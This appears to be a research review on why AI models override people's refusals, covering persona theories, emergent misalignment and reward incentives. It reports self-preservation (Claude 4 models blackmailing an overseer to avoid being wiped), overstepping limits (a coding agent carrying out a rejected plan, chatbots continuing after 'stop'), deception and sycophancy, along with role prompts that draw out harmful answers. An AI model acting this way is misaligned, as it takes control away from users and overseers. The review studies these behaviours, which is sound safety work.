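Their filter was also deliberately crude, because they cared more about catching every relevant document than about keeping harmless ones. It removed, for example, a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a free networking course. Refusals would be much harder to filter. Text about AI usually contains recognisable terms, but many refusals don't, so a list of words could catch them only by removing a large share of all dialogue.

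Removing them could also have drawbacks. On the personality tests, the filtered base model's answers were closer to random, which Tice and colleagues attribute to a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave. A model trained without accounts of people ignoring refusals might be worse at recognising coercion when a user describes it.

Developers can also keep the bad text and change how it appears. OpenAI mentions two earlier examples. Korbak and colleagues (2023) brought human preferences into pretraining by using control sequences, which are markers that label the kind of text a model is reading. To make pretraining safer, Maini and colleagues (2025) paraphrased undesirable text to put it in context. As OpenAI describes them, neither project was about refusals between people.

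Labels may not be enough, since the warnings in the *Negation Neglect* experiments helped little. Control sequences may work better, because the developer can later start every conversation with the one that marks good text. Fan fiction's content tags could serve as control sequences, but most of the milder refusals in novels, films and sales talk have no tags.

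## Do models override refusals because they are playing a character?

Playing a character could explain many overrides in role-play, but it is a weaker explanation for a coding agent that ignores a person's refusal. Researchers have shown that training and conversation can both shift a model towards characters it learned in pretraining, and that the model then tends to behave worse. But none of the main experiments measured what the model does when a person refuses something.

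### How the character account works

Marks and colleagues treat the Assistant as one of many characters that a model can produce. On their account, the model also learns during pretraining roughly how likely each character is to be speaking, and post-training then acts as evidence about the Assistant. If developers train the model to give a certain answer, characters who would give that answer become more likely and the others less likely.

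In one experiment discussed in the conversation, researchers trained a model to respond like the good Terminator from *Terminator 2*. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film takes place, it behaved like the evil Terminator instead.

If x is the conversation up to and including a refusal, and c stands for a character, the chance of an override is

$$P(\text{override} \mid x) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\, P(\text{override} \mid x, c)$$

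The first factor is a character's weight, or how likely that character is to be the one speaking. The second is the chance that the character carries on after the human refuses.

Suppose that an assistant overrides 1% of refusals and a domineering story character overrides 60%. (These numbers are invented.) If the story character has a weight of 10% and the assistant has the rest, the model overrides

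$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 6.9\%$$

of refusals. With a weight of 50% each, the figure is 30.5%. Even at 10%, the story character is responsible for 87% of the overrides. A model could therefore have learned nearly perfect manners as an assistant and still ignore refusals fairly often, because some conversations bring out a different character.

The account also predicts that one override makes another more likely. After the model overrides one refusal, its own reply is evidence that the story character is speaking. In the example, that character's weight rises from 10% to 87%, so the chance that the model also overrides the next refusal is about 52%. If the model had respected the first refusal, the weight would have fallen to about 4%. Marks and colleagues describe a similar effect when people trick models into answering harmful requests, in which a response that begins by agreeing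 usually continues to agree.

Pretraining text supplies both the domineering characters a model might play and the people on whom it bases the Assistant, and either could affect how often the model overrides refusals. Fiction could therefore lead a model to override refusals while playing a domineering character, without making the Assistant itself any more persistent.

### Narrow training and broad changes

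Much of the evidence for the account comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one bad thing makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that most of the effect disappeared when Betley's team presented almost identical code as material for a security course. In that context, the code no longer implied that its author meant harm.

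Marks and colleagues compare training a model to raising a child. A child praised for bullying learns to bully, while a child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act. A novel in which a suitor ignores a refusal is closer to the school play, since it teaches the model about suitors rather than the Assistant.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They generated 6,000 user questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with both correct and incorrect answers. The model became broadly misaligned when trained on the incorrect answers but not when trained on the correct ones.

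They then compared the model before and after training with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler patterns called features. From 2.1 million features they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, then narrowed these to the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The most important, which they call the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the misaligned versions. Two of the other features respond to fan fiction, and several respond to sarcasm.

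Training on only about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment, and a similar amount of good health advice left 0.5%. This fits the idea that the bad training had changed which character the model was playing without removing the Assistant character.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests this more directly. It identifies a small set of internal directions that the model already used for characters. Blocking these directions during training on bad examples reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model with no such training produced misalignment of up to 45.4%.

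Chen and colleagues (2025) developed a simpler way to measure a character's traits. They calculate a persona vector, which is the difference between a model's average internal activity in responses that show a trait and in responses that don't:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}$$

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that adding a trait's vector to the model's activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting it suppresses the trait. Chen and colleagues found vectors for evil, flattering users and making things up. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that when training had moved a model farther along one of these vectors, the model tended to show the trait more strongly.

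These studies measured general malice and a few other traits. Wang and colleagues' 44 test questions cover topics such as health, unethical advice and what the model would do as ruler of the world, but no category covers a person turning down something the model proposed. Researchers could calculate a persona vector for pressing on after a person refuses, but apparently nobody has published one.

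### From villains on the web to a bad assistant

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) came closest to connecting bad characters with the text they may come from. The researchers trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, which made 17% to 35% of the models' answers misaligned. They then identified features that caused misalignment when strengthened. Strengthening one of these features in Google's Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned without any harmful training.

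The researchers searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated 23 of these features. Many of the top pages were about villains, domination and coercive control. They included fan-site descriptions of fictional characters and first-person accounts of abuse. Few pages of adult content activated a given feature, but those that did activated it strongly, in some cases because they described coercive submission.

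According to the fiction hypothesis, this kind of text teaches models to override refusals. Vetter and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B on it, and the table shows the results.

| Training material | Highest share of misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice written by a language model | 35.0% |
| Web pages that activated its "harmful persona" feature, tidied up | 4.6% |
| Questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same pages | 10.4% |
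| Questions and answers that a language model wrote from random pages | 4.0% |

The web pages had little effect, and the 4.6% is less meaningful than it looks because 32% of that model's answers were incoherent. Rewriting the same material as questions and answers had a clearer effect, and the model stayed mostly coherent.

Vetter and colleagues suggest that such examples attach a character from pretraining to the role of assistant rather than create a new character. On this view, a model trained on novels with a domineering hero wouldn't act like him as the assistant until something connected him to that role. A role-play prompt or careless post-training could make that connection.

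The experiment is a limited test of pretraining. All four models had already been through post-training, so it shows what a small amount of such text does late in training, not what a large amount does early on. The pages also came from a public collection that only resembles the models' own training text. Even if a page activates a feature, the page may not have helped create that feature.

### Problems for the account

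Some results can't be explained by a model simply switching from one character to another. Wang and colleagues found that different training data led to different mixtures of bad behaviour, none of which matched the effect of any single feature. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that bad training also damages a model's ability to keep its characters apart. A model could then override a refusal because it is mixing up its characters rather than playing a villain.

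In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained the open model Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad examples. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, as a consistent villain might, while others behaved harmfully but identified themselves as aligned AI systems. A model's description of itself is therefore poor evidence of how it would treat a refusal.

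Characters can also influence one another. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user was about to toss a coin to choose the Assistant's task. Heads meant solving a harmless probability problem, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. The model continued the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it generally favoured the outcome that led to the Assistant's preferred task, while its base model mostly gave both outcomes about equal chances. So the Assistant's preferences had affected the user's text. If respect for refusals spreads in the same way, good post-training might also make story characters a little less persistent.

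A model might also learn to switch between characters to serve a goal that none of the characters has. Marks and colleagues imagine a model trained to keep users engaged, which learns to play whichever character holds a user's attention. In a companion app, such a model could switch to a clingy character when someone says goodbye. It would have learned that character in pretraining, but it would play it because the company rewarded engagement.

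### Drifting away from the Assistant

For *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues had three open models play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost. The models answered 240 questions in each role, under five prompts. In all three models, the main difference between roles was how closely they resembled the default Assistant, with consultants and reviewers near the Assistant end and ghosts and bards near the other. The researchers call this the Assistant axis.

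A similar axis exists in base models. Pushing two base models towards the Assistant end made them describe themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals. The Assistant therefore seems to be based partly on people in the training text, though apparently not mainly on villains or suitors.

The three models gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time when asked harmful questions directly, and 65% to 89% of the time when a prompt first assigned them a character likely to cooperate. A character's distance from the Assistant didn't fully explain how often it gave harmful answers, since an angel and a demon were about equally far away but the demon gave more of them.

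Models also drifted without being told to play a role. Lu and colleagues had other models act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the Assistant when the subject was coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. In one example, a simulated user said they would never talk to anyone else again, and Qwen 3 32B promised to be with them forever.

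If agents behave similarly, drift probably doesn't explain why the coding agent implemented a rejected plan. More likely, the Assistant's own chance of overriding a refusal was too high. Drift is more plausible in companion apps, where conversations are often emotional.

The user's latest message predicted a model's position on the axis fairly well, explaining 53% to 77% of the variation. In one conversation, a user had Qwen play a broker who deals in inside information. After several ordinary requests for explanations, the model moved back towards the Assistant. It then declined to help with a fake passport about half the time, although it had answered every earlier harmful question.

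A user might therefore bring the Assistant back by making a plain, practical request to end the scene. A distressed user might instead move the model further from the Assistant, because emotional disclosures were among the messages that had this effect most strongly. This is an inference, since Lu and colleagues didn't study refusals. They also used simulated users and fairly small models without reasoning.

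They did develop a method that could test the idea. It keeps a model from moving too far from the Assistant by changing its internal activity h:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here v is the direction of the Assistant, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activity points that way, and τ is a minimum. The formula raises the measure to the minimum if it is below it, and otherwise changes nothing. This cut harmful answers to the role-based prompts by nearly 60% without making the models less capable on standard tests. Qwen still played the broker, but it steered the user towards legal alternatives or declined.

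### The characters people ask for

In many role-plays, a character is domineering because a user wrote it that way. On Character.AI, anyone can write a character description, which the company's software passes to a language model. For *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected 5,761,412 of these descriptions and analysed 2,468 of them, 1,468 from the most popular characters and 1,000 chosen at random.

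| What the description sets up | Popular characters | Random characters |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship with the user, or the prospect of one | 63% | 51% |
| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| Obsessive or otherwise unhealthy attachment | 18% | 9% |

The last three rows are shares of all characters, not just the intimate ones, so unequal power could apply to at most about two fifths of the popular intimate characters. Where power was unequal, the character usually had more of it than the user, for example as the user's boss.

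One popular character is a celebrity chief executive who employs the user as his assistant. In the scene its creator wrote, the user tries to tell him there is too much work, and he replies, "Good girls don't talk back, do they?" The creator made the character dismissive before anyone else chatted with him, so a model that continues in this style is following its prompt. Pretraining on romances may help it play the part convincingly.

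Kieserman and colleagues studied descriptions rather than conversations, so they can't say how often these characters continued after a user refused. They also leave open whether a violent description reliably produces a violent chatbot.

The researchers read 2,078 Reddit posts by people who use the site. Some complained that chatbots turned sexual uninvited, even in role-plays about parents and children. One user, who couldn't see the training data, guessed that the bots had learned this from "dubcon" (dubious consent) fan fiction, in which it is unclear whether a character agrees to sex. That could explain why a wholesome character would start flirting, which the character's description often can't. But some family characters had suggestive descriptions, and post-training on romantic chats could have the same effect.

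After Character.AI tightened its filters, complaints about too little sexual content were far more common than complaints about too much. This doesn't show that overrides are rare, because the posts came from chatbot forums, and someone who wants more intimacy in general may still want a particular scene to stop.

People also ask general chatbots for fiction. *AI Fiction in the Wild* found fiction in more than a third of over 500,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT, although a group of heavy users produced much of it. Some of them requested versions of the same story for months, and one revised a time-travel story in more than 30 conversations. These users direct the story as well as read it, so when they say "no", they often mean that the model should write it differently.

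### A no in the story and a no to the system

In role-play, a refusal may come from the character or from the user, and either way it normally reaches the model as text typed into the same box. The examples in this table are invented.

| What the user types | Who is refusing | How to respect it |
|---|---|---|
| "No," she says, and steps back. | The character | Continue only if the user has agreed to a scene with resistance |
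| She walks out and takes the train home. | The character, by the user's decision | Let her leave |
| No, make him apologise instead. | The user, about the draft | Rewrite the scene |
| Stop. I don't want this. | The user | End the scene |
| No. | Unclear | Pause and ask |

In the second example, if the model writes that she changes her mind on the platform and comes back, it has overridden the user, who controls that character, even though it has stayed in the story. Some of the reports Yang collected describe such overrides.

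Whether a refusal could be part of the fiction depends on what the user agreed to. Someone who chose a mafia romance has agreed to a menacing character, though not to everything he might do. A Replika user who set the relationship to "brother" had not agreed to a seduction, so refusing one could not be part of an agreed fiction.

If models override refusals because they are playing a character, their worst mistake is to treat a user's "no" as a line in the story and answer it in character. This could explain why a chatbot told a teenager that it would continue after being told to stop. But it doesn't excuse the system, because its developers chose to let the character decide whether the story ends.

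People who act out resistance with a partner often agree on a safeword, which always means stop. An app could similarly offer a stop button that ends the scene without any input from the model.

No published experiment appears to compare how models respond to a character's refusal and to the user's own. Researchers could run the same scene many times and vary only who says stop. They could also keep the refusal the same and change the character the model plays, for example by renaming the assistant, or use the method from Lu and colleagues to keep the model close to its Assistant persona. If the model then stopped ignoring the user's refusals, the character it was playing would be the likely cause. If it ignored them just as often, the cause would more likely be something the Assistant itself had learned.

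## Does post-training reliably override what pretraining taught?

Post-training can change much of what a model learned in pretraining, but it works less reliably in situations that its examples didn't cover. Anthropic reached this conclusion when it investigated why its Claude 4 models blackmailed people in fictional tests. Nobody appears to have done a similar investigation into why models override human refusals. Post-training itself might also cause some overrides.

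### Why Claude 4 blackmailed people

In one of the tests, a company asks a model to read emails and send replies. The model learns that Kyle, who has authority over it, is about to wipe it, and that he is having an affair. It can threaten to expose him unless he cancels the wipe. In other tests, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The blackmail resembles an override, because a model that blackmails Kyle is trying to reverse a decision that people were entitled to make. But Kyle isn't refusing anything the model proposed.

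Kutasov and colleagues attribute Claude 4's misbehavior to gaps in safety training rather than to accidental rewards or bad habits from unrelated training. The vast majority of the model's training in good conduct used ordinary chats without tools, which had been enough when models were used only for chat. They argue that when the model was given tools and a dramatic situation, it treated the prompt as the opening of a story and continued it the way its pretraining text suggested an AI would behave.

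In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was named Claude. Post-training had evidently attached some of the good conduct to the character called Claude. But the model still misbehaved quite often when the AI was named Claude, so a switch to another character can explain only part of the problem.

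The researchers also trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI systems. Another pretrained model generated the stories to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the values and behaviour it wants from Claude. None of the stories targeted blackmail or the other test scenarios. After the same general chat training, the model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less often than one that wasn't. Both models had finished pretraining before Anthropic published its blackmail tests, so their pretraining data couldn't have described those tests.

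This is good evidence that a model's expectations about AI systems affect its conduct after post-training, but weaker evidence about where the bad expectations came from. Kutasov and colleagues think science fiction is the most likely source, but they didn't search the pretraining text for such stories or train a model without them. New stories could help by showing a good example even if fiction didn't cause the original problem.

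### Examples, reasons and advice

Training the model on examples of how to behave in similar situations helped surprisingly little. Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it didn't. The table gives the average rate of misaligned actions across the three kinds of test.

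| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Approximate size | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of good conduct | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Examples of good conduct with better reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million tokens | 1% |

To get better reasoning, the researchers added instructions to the system prompt when generating responses, then removed them before training. The most effective instructions were to acknowledge uncertainty, follow established rules, and argue against any rule that seemed unjust but leave the final decision to humans. With these instructions, the model reasoned more about its ethical obligations. Without them, it usually made the same choice but explained it less.

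Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. The instructions may have improved the responses in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasons. But the result suggests that a thousand examples of an agent stopping after "no" might teach less than a smaller number in which the agent also explains why the decision belongs to the user.

The advice was more efficient and less like the tests. In it, the user faces the dilemma and the model only has to respond thoughtfully. In one published example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more than 10% of the network without human approval. The rule dates from an incident in which an automated response cut power to 47,000 customers. Claude suggests finding out what went wrong in that incident and looking for ways to make approvals faster, but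 doesn't recommend a new threshold.

This example is about a standing prohibition, and the response treats the reason for it as important. The quality of such responses mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution more closely, and without this step the rate of misaligned actions was 19%. (Elsewhere the researchers say that the advice reduced misalignment to zero, but the figures they give for this comparison imply about 1%.)

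Training a model on situations close to the test can also hide a problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't have that training. Similarly, a developer might train a model to stop when users type "stop" and get perfect results on that test, while the model still ignores "maybe another time".

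### Teaching the constitution

Kutasov and colleagues also used synthetic document training, which is further training on machine-written texts that resemble pretraining documents. They had Claude write blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other documents consistent with the constitution, including some critical of it. Training on these documents together with stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This result isn't directly comparable with the ones in the table, because it covers only blackmail and starts from a model with much less post-training.

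About 12,000 of the stories emphasized good mental health. Their AI characters set healthy boundaries, dealt with self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations, and the narration described their thoughts. Adding these stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations, so they might also help stop a companion chatbot from clinging to users who want to leave. But Kutasov and colleagues are unsure whether the psychological content mattered, or whether any stories about kind AI systems would have worked equally well.

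The training didn't fully merge these values with the model's picture of itself. The model gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what it thinks itself, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

The researchers took four versions of a smaller model, three of them trained on constitutional documents, and then trained all four with reinforcement learning aimed at making them harmless. All four became better behaved, but the three trained on the documents kept their advantage. Similarly, some of the differences between Tice and colleagues' models survived post-training.

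Kutasov and colleagues take this as evidence against both explanations based on other parts of training. If the rewards had taught Claude 4 to blackmail people, more reinforcement learning should have made the blackmail worse. However, the researchers deliberately chose the training environments most likely to reduce misbehaviour, so the experiment is weak evidence about environments that reward a model for solving coding problems or completing long tasks. They also say their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage cheating.

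Another finding fits the idea of gaps better. In most of Anthropic's harmlessness environments, a user made a harmful request in a simple chat. The researchers left those requests unchanged but added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts. The model never needed the tools, yet its behaviour on the tests improved faster. Safety training evidently carries over better when it looks more like the situations the model will face.

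If gaps in training also explain overrides, a model should accept a refusal more often in an ordinary chat than when it is working as an agent with tools. The coding agent that implemented a rejected plan fits this prediction. But that agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic had applied the improved training to every model it released from Opus 4.5 onwards, so the improved training wasn't enough to prevent the override.

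### Do models spring back towards pretraining?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models are elastic, meaning that a small amount of further training can pull them back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining. If they are right, a model that has learned to respect refusals could lose some of that behaviour whenever a company fine-tunes it for something else.

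Their argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. Suppose a model has learned a very large collection of pretraining text and a much smaller collection of post-training examples. When it then learns something new, it has to give up some accuracy on both. Ji and colleagues derive that the loss on each collection is inversely proportional to its size, and compare this to two springs joined end to end:

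$$F \propto |\mathcal{D}_i| \cdot \Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\mathcal{P}_{\theta} \,\|\, \mathcal{P}_{\mathcal{D}_i}\right)$$

Here |D_i|, the size of collection i, corresponds to a spring's stiffness. The other factor, how much farther the model's predictions have moved from that collection, corresponds to how far the spring has stretched. The same force F acts on both springs, so the softer one, which represents the smaller collection, stretches more. If the pretraining text were a thousand times as large as the post-training set, the model would lose a thousand times as much of what it learned in post-training as of what it learned in pretraining.

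The derivation makes the strong assumptions that the model learns all the collections together, although developers train in stages, and that the data follow a particular statistical distribution. Ji and colleagues call the second assumption the main theoretical limitation of their work. The formula also counts only the amount of data, but content clearly matters too, since a few million tokens of advice changed Claude's behaviour a great deal.

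The first experiment tested whether a model returns to its earlier behavior more easily than it moves to later behavior. The researchers fine-tuned three Llama models and saved copies at three points. They then trained later copies on responses written by earlier ones, and earlier copies on responses written by later ones. The error during training was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, but some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different responses, so the lower error may partly reflect text that was easier to predict.

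The second experiment more closely resembles fine-tuning a finished model. Ji and colleagues trained two small models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the safe or positive examples started out better, but deteriorated faster and ended up worse than those trained on fewer. Performance fell steeply at first and then levelled off, which they interpret as the model approaching its pretraining behaviour and then resisting further change.

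The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. The largest model in the size comparison had 7 billion parameters, and the pretraining experiment compared versions of one small model trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. Cost prevented the researchers from testing the effect across the whole of pretraining and post-training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on the idea and suggests that the examples most likely to trigger a reversal differ most from what the aligned model would have written.

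Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) found in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* that bad behaviour can disappear just as quickly. They trained base models on misaligned responses and then on harmless ones, and only a few steps of the second stage removed most of the misbehaviour. An AI companion that became pushy because its developer fine-tuned it on flirtatious chats might therefore be easy to correct. The models returned quickly to their starting point however long the first stage lasted, whereas Ji and colleagues found that more first-stage training made the reversal faster.

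Huang and colleagues explain the reversal without giving pretraining text a special role. In the simplest version of their theory, the force that pushes a model back is

$$F_{\text{rebound}} = -p \sum_i a_i^2 + (1-p) \sum_i b_i^2$$

The chance that the model will give a good response is p. Each a_i is the probability of a particular next token when the response is going to be good, and b_i is the probability of that token when the response is going to be bad. The sum of the a_i² is 1 if every good response starts with the same token, and 0.1 if good responses are spread evenly over ten opening tokens. A model that has learned a single stock phrase should therefore lose its good behaviour more easily than one that has learned varied openings.

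The researchers tested this with four sets of safe answers, ranging from a fixed template to a wide variety of styles. Models trained on the narrower sets were less safe to begin with and became unsafe faster, even when the second stage used a general set of instructions unrelated to safety. However, the researchers had already used that general set to prepare the models, so returning to it may have helped restore their earlier behaviour.

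Post-training also affected how quickly models learned later, even after its effect on their behaviour seemed to have gone. Huang and colleagues trained models to be safe, reversed the training until their safety scores were near the original level, and then trained them to be safe again. Models with more initial safety training relearned faster. The same was true of misbehaviour, so a model that appears to have stopped ignoring refusals might quickly relearn to ignore them. All of these results come from supervised fine-tuning with limited data, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the theory holds at the scale of commercial training.

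Elasticity can't explain why a finished model overrides a refusal during a conversation, because chatting with a model doesn't change its parameters. It is more relevant when businesses fine-tune someone else's model, as many makers of companion apps and customer service bots could do.

Trained behaviour can also be too hard to change. Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, asked two small models whether to allow or remove medical claims and social media posts, first without a policy and then with one in the system prompt. Llama 3.1 8B reversed only 10.2% of its decisions to allow a medical claim when the policy became stricter, but 69.4% of its decisions to remove one when the policy became more lenient. The models had been through both pretraining and post-training, so the experiment can't show which was responsible.

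The 10.2% figure probably exaggerates the resistance. Barreto and colleagues apparently assumed that the stricter policy conflicted with every claim the model had first allowed, even well-supported claims that the policy would also allow. A model that correctly continued to allow such a claim would then count as having ignored the instruction. The same problem affects their finding that fine-tuning made the models less responsive in six of eight cases. In one of those cases, most of the apparent failures were posts that were neither hateful nor offensive.

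### Rewards for finishing the task

Reinforcement learning might teach a model to ignore refusals even if its pretraining text always showed people respecting them. Developers increasingly train agents by rewarding outcomes, such as a program that passes its tests. If a simulated user says no halfway through, the automatic score may still depend only on whether the program works.

Suppose that carrying on has a chance q of finishing the task, which earns a reward R. Ignoring the refusal costs a penalty C, but the scoring system notices only a share d of such cases. Stopping earns S. Training then favours carrying on whenever

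$$qR - dC > S$$

With invented values of R = 1, q = 0.8, C = 1, d = 0.1 and S = 0, carrying on earns 0.7 and stopping earns 0. Raising the reward for stopping to 0.8 would reverse the incentive. Developers could also increase the penalty or improve the scoring system, so reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably teach a model to override refusals.

A more likely problem is that nobody ever says no to the model during training. The model would then learn nothing directly about refusals, but it would often be trained to persist, for example by trying another route when a command fails. An agent could learn to treat a user's no like an error message. It would then behave like the hero of a seduction plot who tries a different approach after being refused, even if fiction had no influence on it.

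There is little evidence either way. AuthorizationBench tested only finished models, so it can't show what role rewards played. Apparently no one has published an experiment that rewards a model for finishing tasks and then counts how often it overrides a person. Researchers could easily adapt Kutasov and colleagues' method by saving copies of a model throughout training on coding tasks and having each one respond to the same refused proposal, to see whether overrides become more common.

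OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release while it strengthened its training environments and monitoring, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It also put its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment. These were general precautions, and the company did not link them to ignored refusals.

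### Models that give way too easily

Post-training could also reduce overrides by making models too yielding. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the model's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content the same. They fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and asked them questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

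The warmer models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.43 percentage points on average. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points.) When users stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the gap was 11 points. It was also larger than average when users said they were sad. Training two of the models to be cold and direct on the same conversations mostly left their accuracy unchanged or improved it, so the warmth, rather than fine-tuning in general, was probably responsible.

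A model that agrees with a false statement is not necessarily better at respecting a refusal. If a user wrongly says "No, it's London", the model should politely disagree, but if the user says "No, don't book it", the model should comply. Training that makes a model give in both times would lower its override rate but make it less reliable. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test refusals like "don't book it", so it is unknown whether warmth has this effect.

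Warmth could even lead companion apps to override users' refusals more often. A warm chatbot may answer a goodbye with a fond farewell or a plea to stay, and both could count as warm. The training set was designed to change the style of responses, not to teach the model when to let someone leave.

The audit by Lyu and colleagues showed that yielding to the user also does not protect anyone else who refuses. The warmer models were no more likely to help with openly harmful requests on a standard safety test. But they might accept a man's claim that his wife didn't really mean it when she told him to stop checking her phone.

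A low override rate is therefore a good sign only if the model can also go against its user when it should. A fair test would include proposals that the user refuses, mistaken corrections from the user, and refusals by people outside the conversation. A model that simply deferred to its user would accept the user's refusals but do badly on the other two.

### What developers' rules say about stopping

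Developers now publish fairly detailed rules on when a model should stop. The newest version of OpenAI's Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, has a separate principle on supporting human oversight and correction. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026), models must cooperate when authorized people monitor, correct, replace or shut them down, and must obey instructions to pause or abandon a task. The previous version already said that a model must not aim to avoid being shut down, but had no separate section on cooperation.

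OpenAI gave the principle its highest level of authority, so nothing in a conversation can override it. That should prevent a developer from making a companion chatbot ignore an authorized order to stop. But the principle mainly concerns the people responsible for controlling the system. An ordinary user who turns down a romantic advance relies more on the parts of the Spec that protect users' right to make their own decisions.

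One of those parts addresses the mistake of the coding agent that took "no" to mean "just do it". *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that allows a model to consider how a user might feel after more thought, but not to treat that prediction as a decision the user has already made. A model may therefore point out the advantages of a plan the user rejected, but expecting the user to change their mind does not permit it to carry out the plan.

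The Spec also has an example in which the refusal came first. A user once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, and now wants a lava cake. The Spec treats both placing the order straight away and flatly declining as violations, because the first ignores the earlier request and the second gives it too much weight. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait. That seems a sensible way to handle a standing prohibition that conflicts with a later request, at least when the stakes are this low.

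Under another rule, according to Mowshowitz, a model should not evade a prohibition by delegating the forbidden action or doing it indirectly. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model should also carry over corrections from earlier conversations, so that users don't have to repeat themselves, and distinguish what a user said from what it has inferred. It also needs explicit and specific permission before causing side effects that would seriously burden the user. OpenAI moved this last rule from the highest level to one that users can waive, which Mowshowitz regrets.

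These rules leave room for interpretation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human intentions and values in addition to the specific instructions they receive. This should help models recognize soft refusals, which a literal reading would miss. But it could also encourage a model to disregard a plain "no" in search of a deeper intention. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

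Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic relies less on rules and more on character. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic describes the constitution as a crucial part of training that directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but warns that Claude may not always live up to it. The blackmail research gives an idea of the behaviour Anthropic wants. After training on ethical advice, a model about to be wiped considered blackmail, telling the managers about the affair, and trying to preserve itself. It then chose to comply because the company had a right to make the decision.

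Microsoft has most directly addressed the conflict between stopping and finishing a task. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), an article in THE Journal, describes a September draft that ranks human control above completing a task. Under the draft, models must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. If developers scored training runs this way, stopping after a refusal would no longer count as a failure. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

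Written rules don't show how models behave, and OpenAI says that its released models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. In September 2026 it shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's account that the problems included deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. Post-training had evidently failed to make the model reliable enough, but the reports don't say whether it ever carried on after a person told it no.
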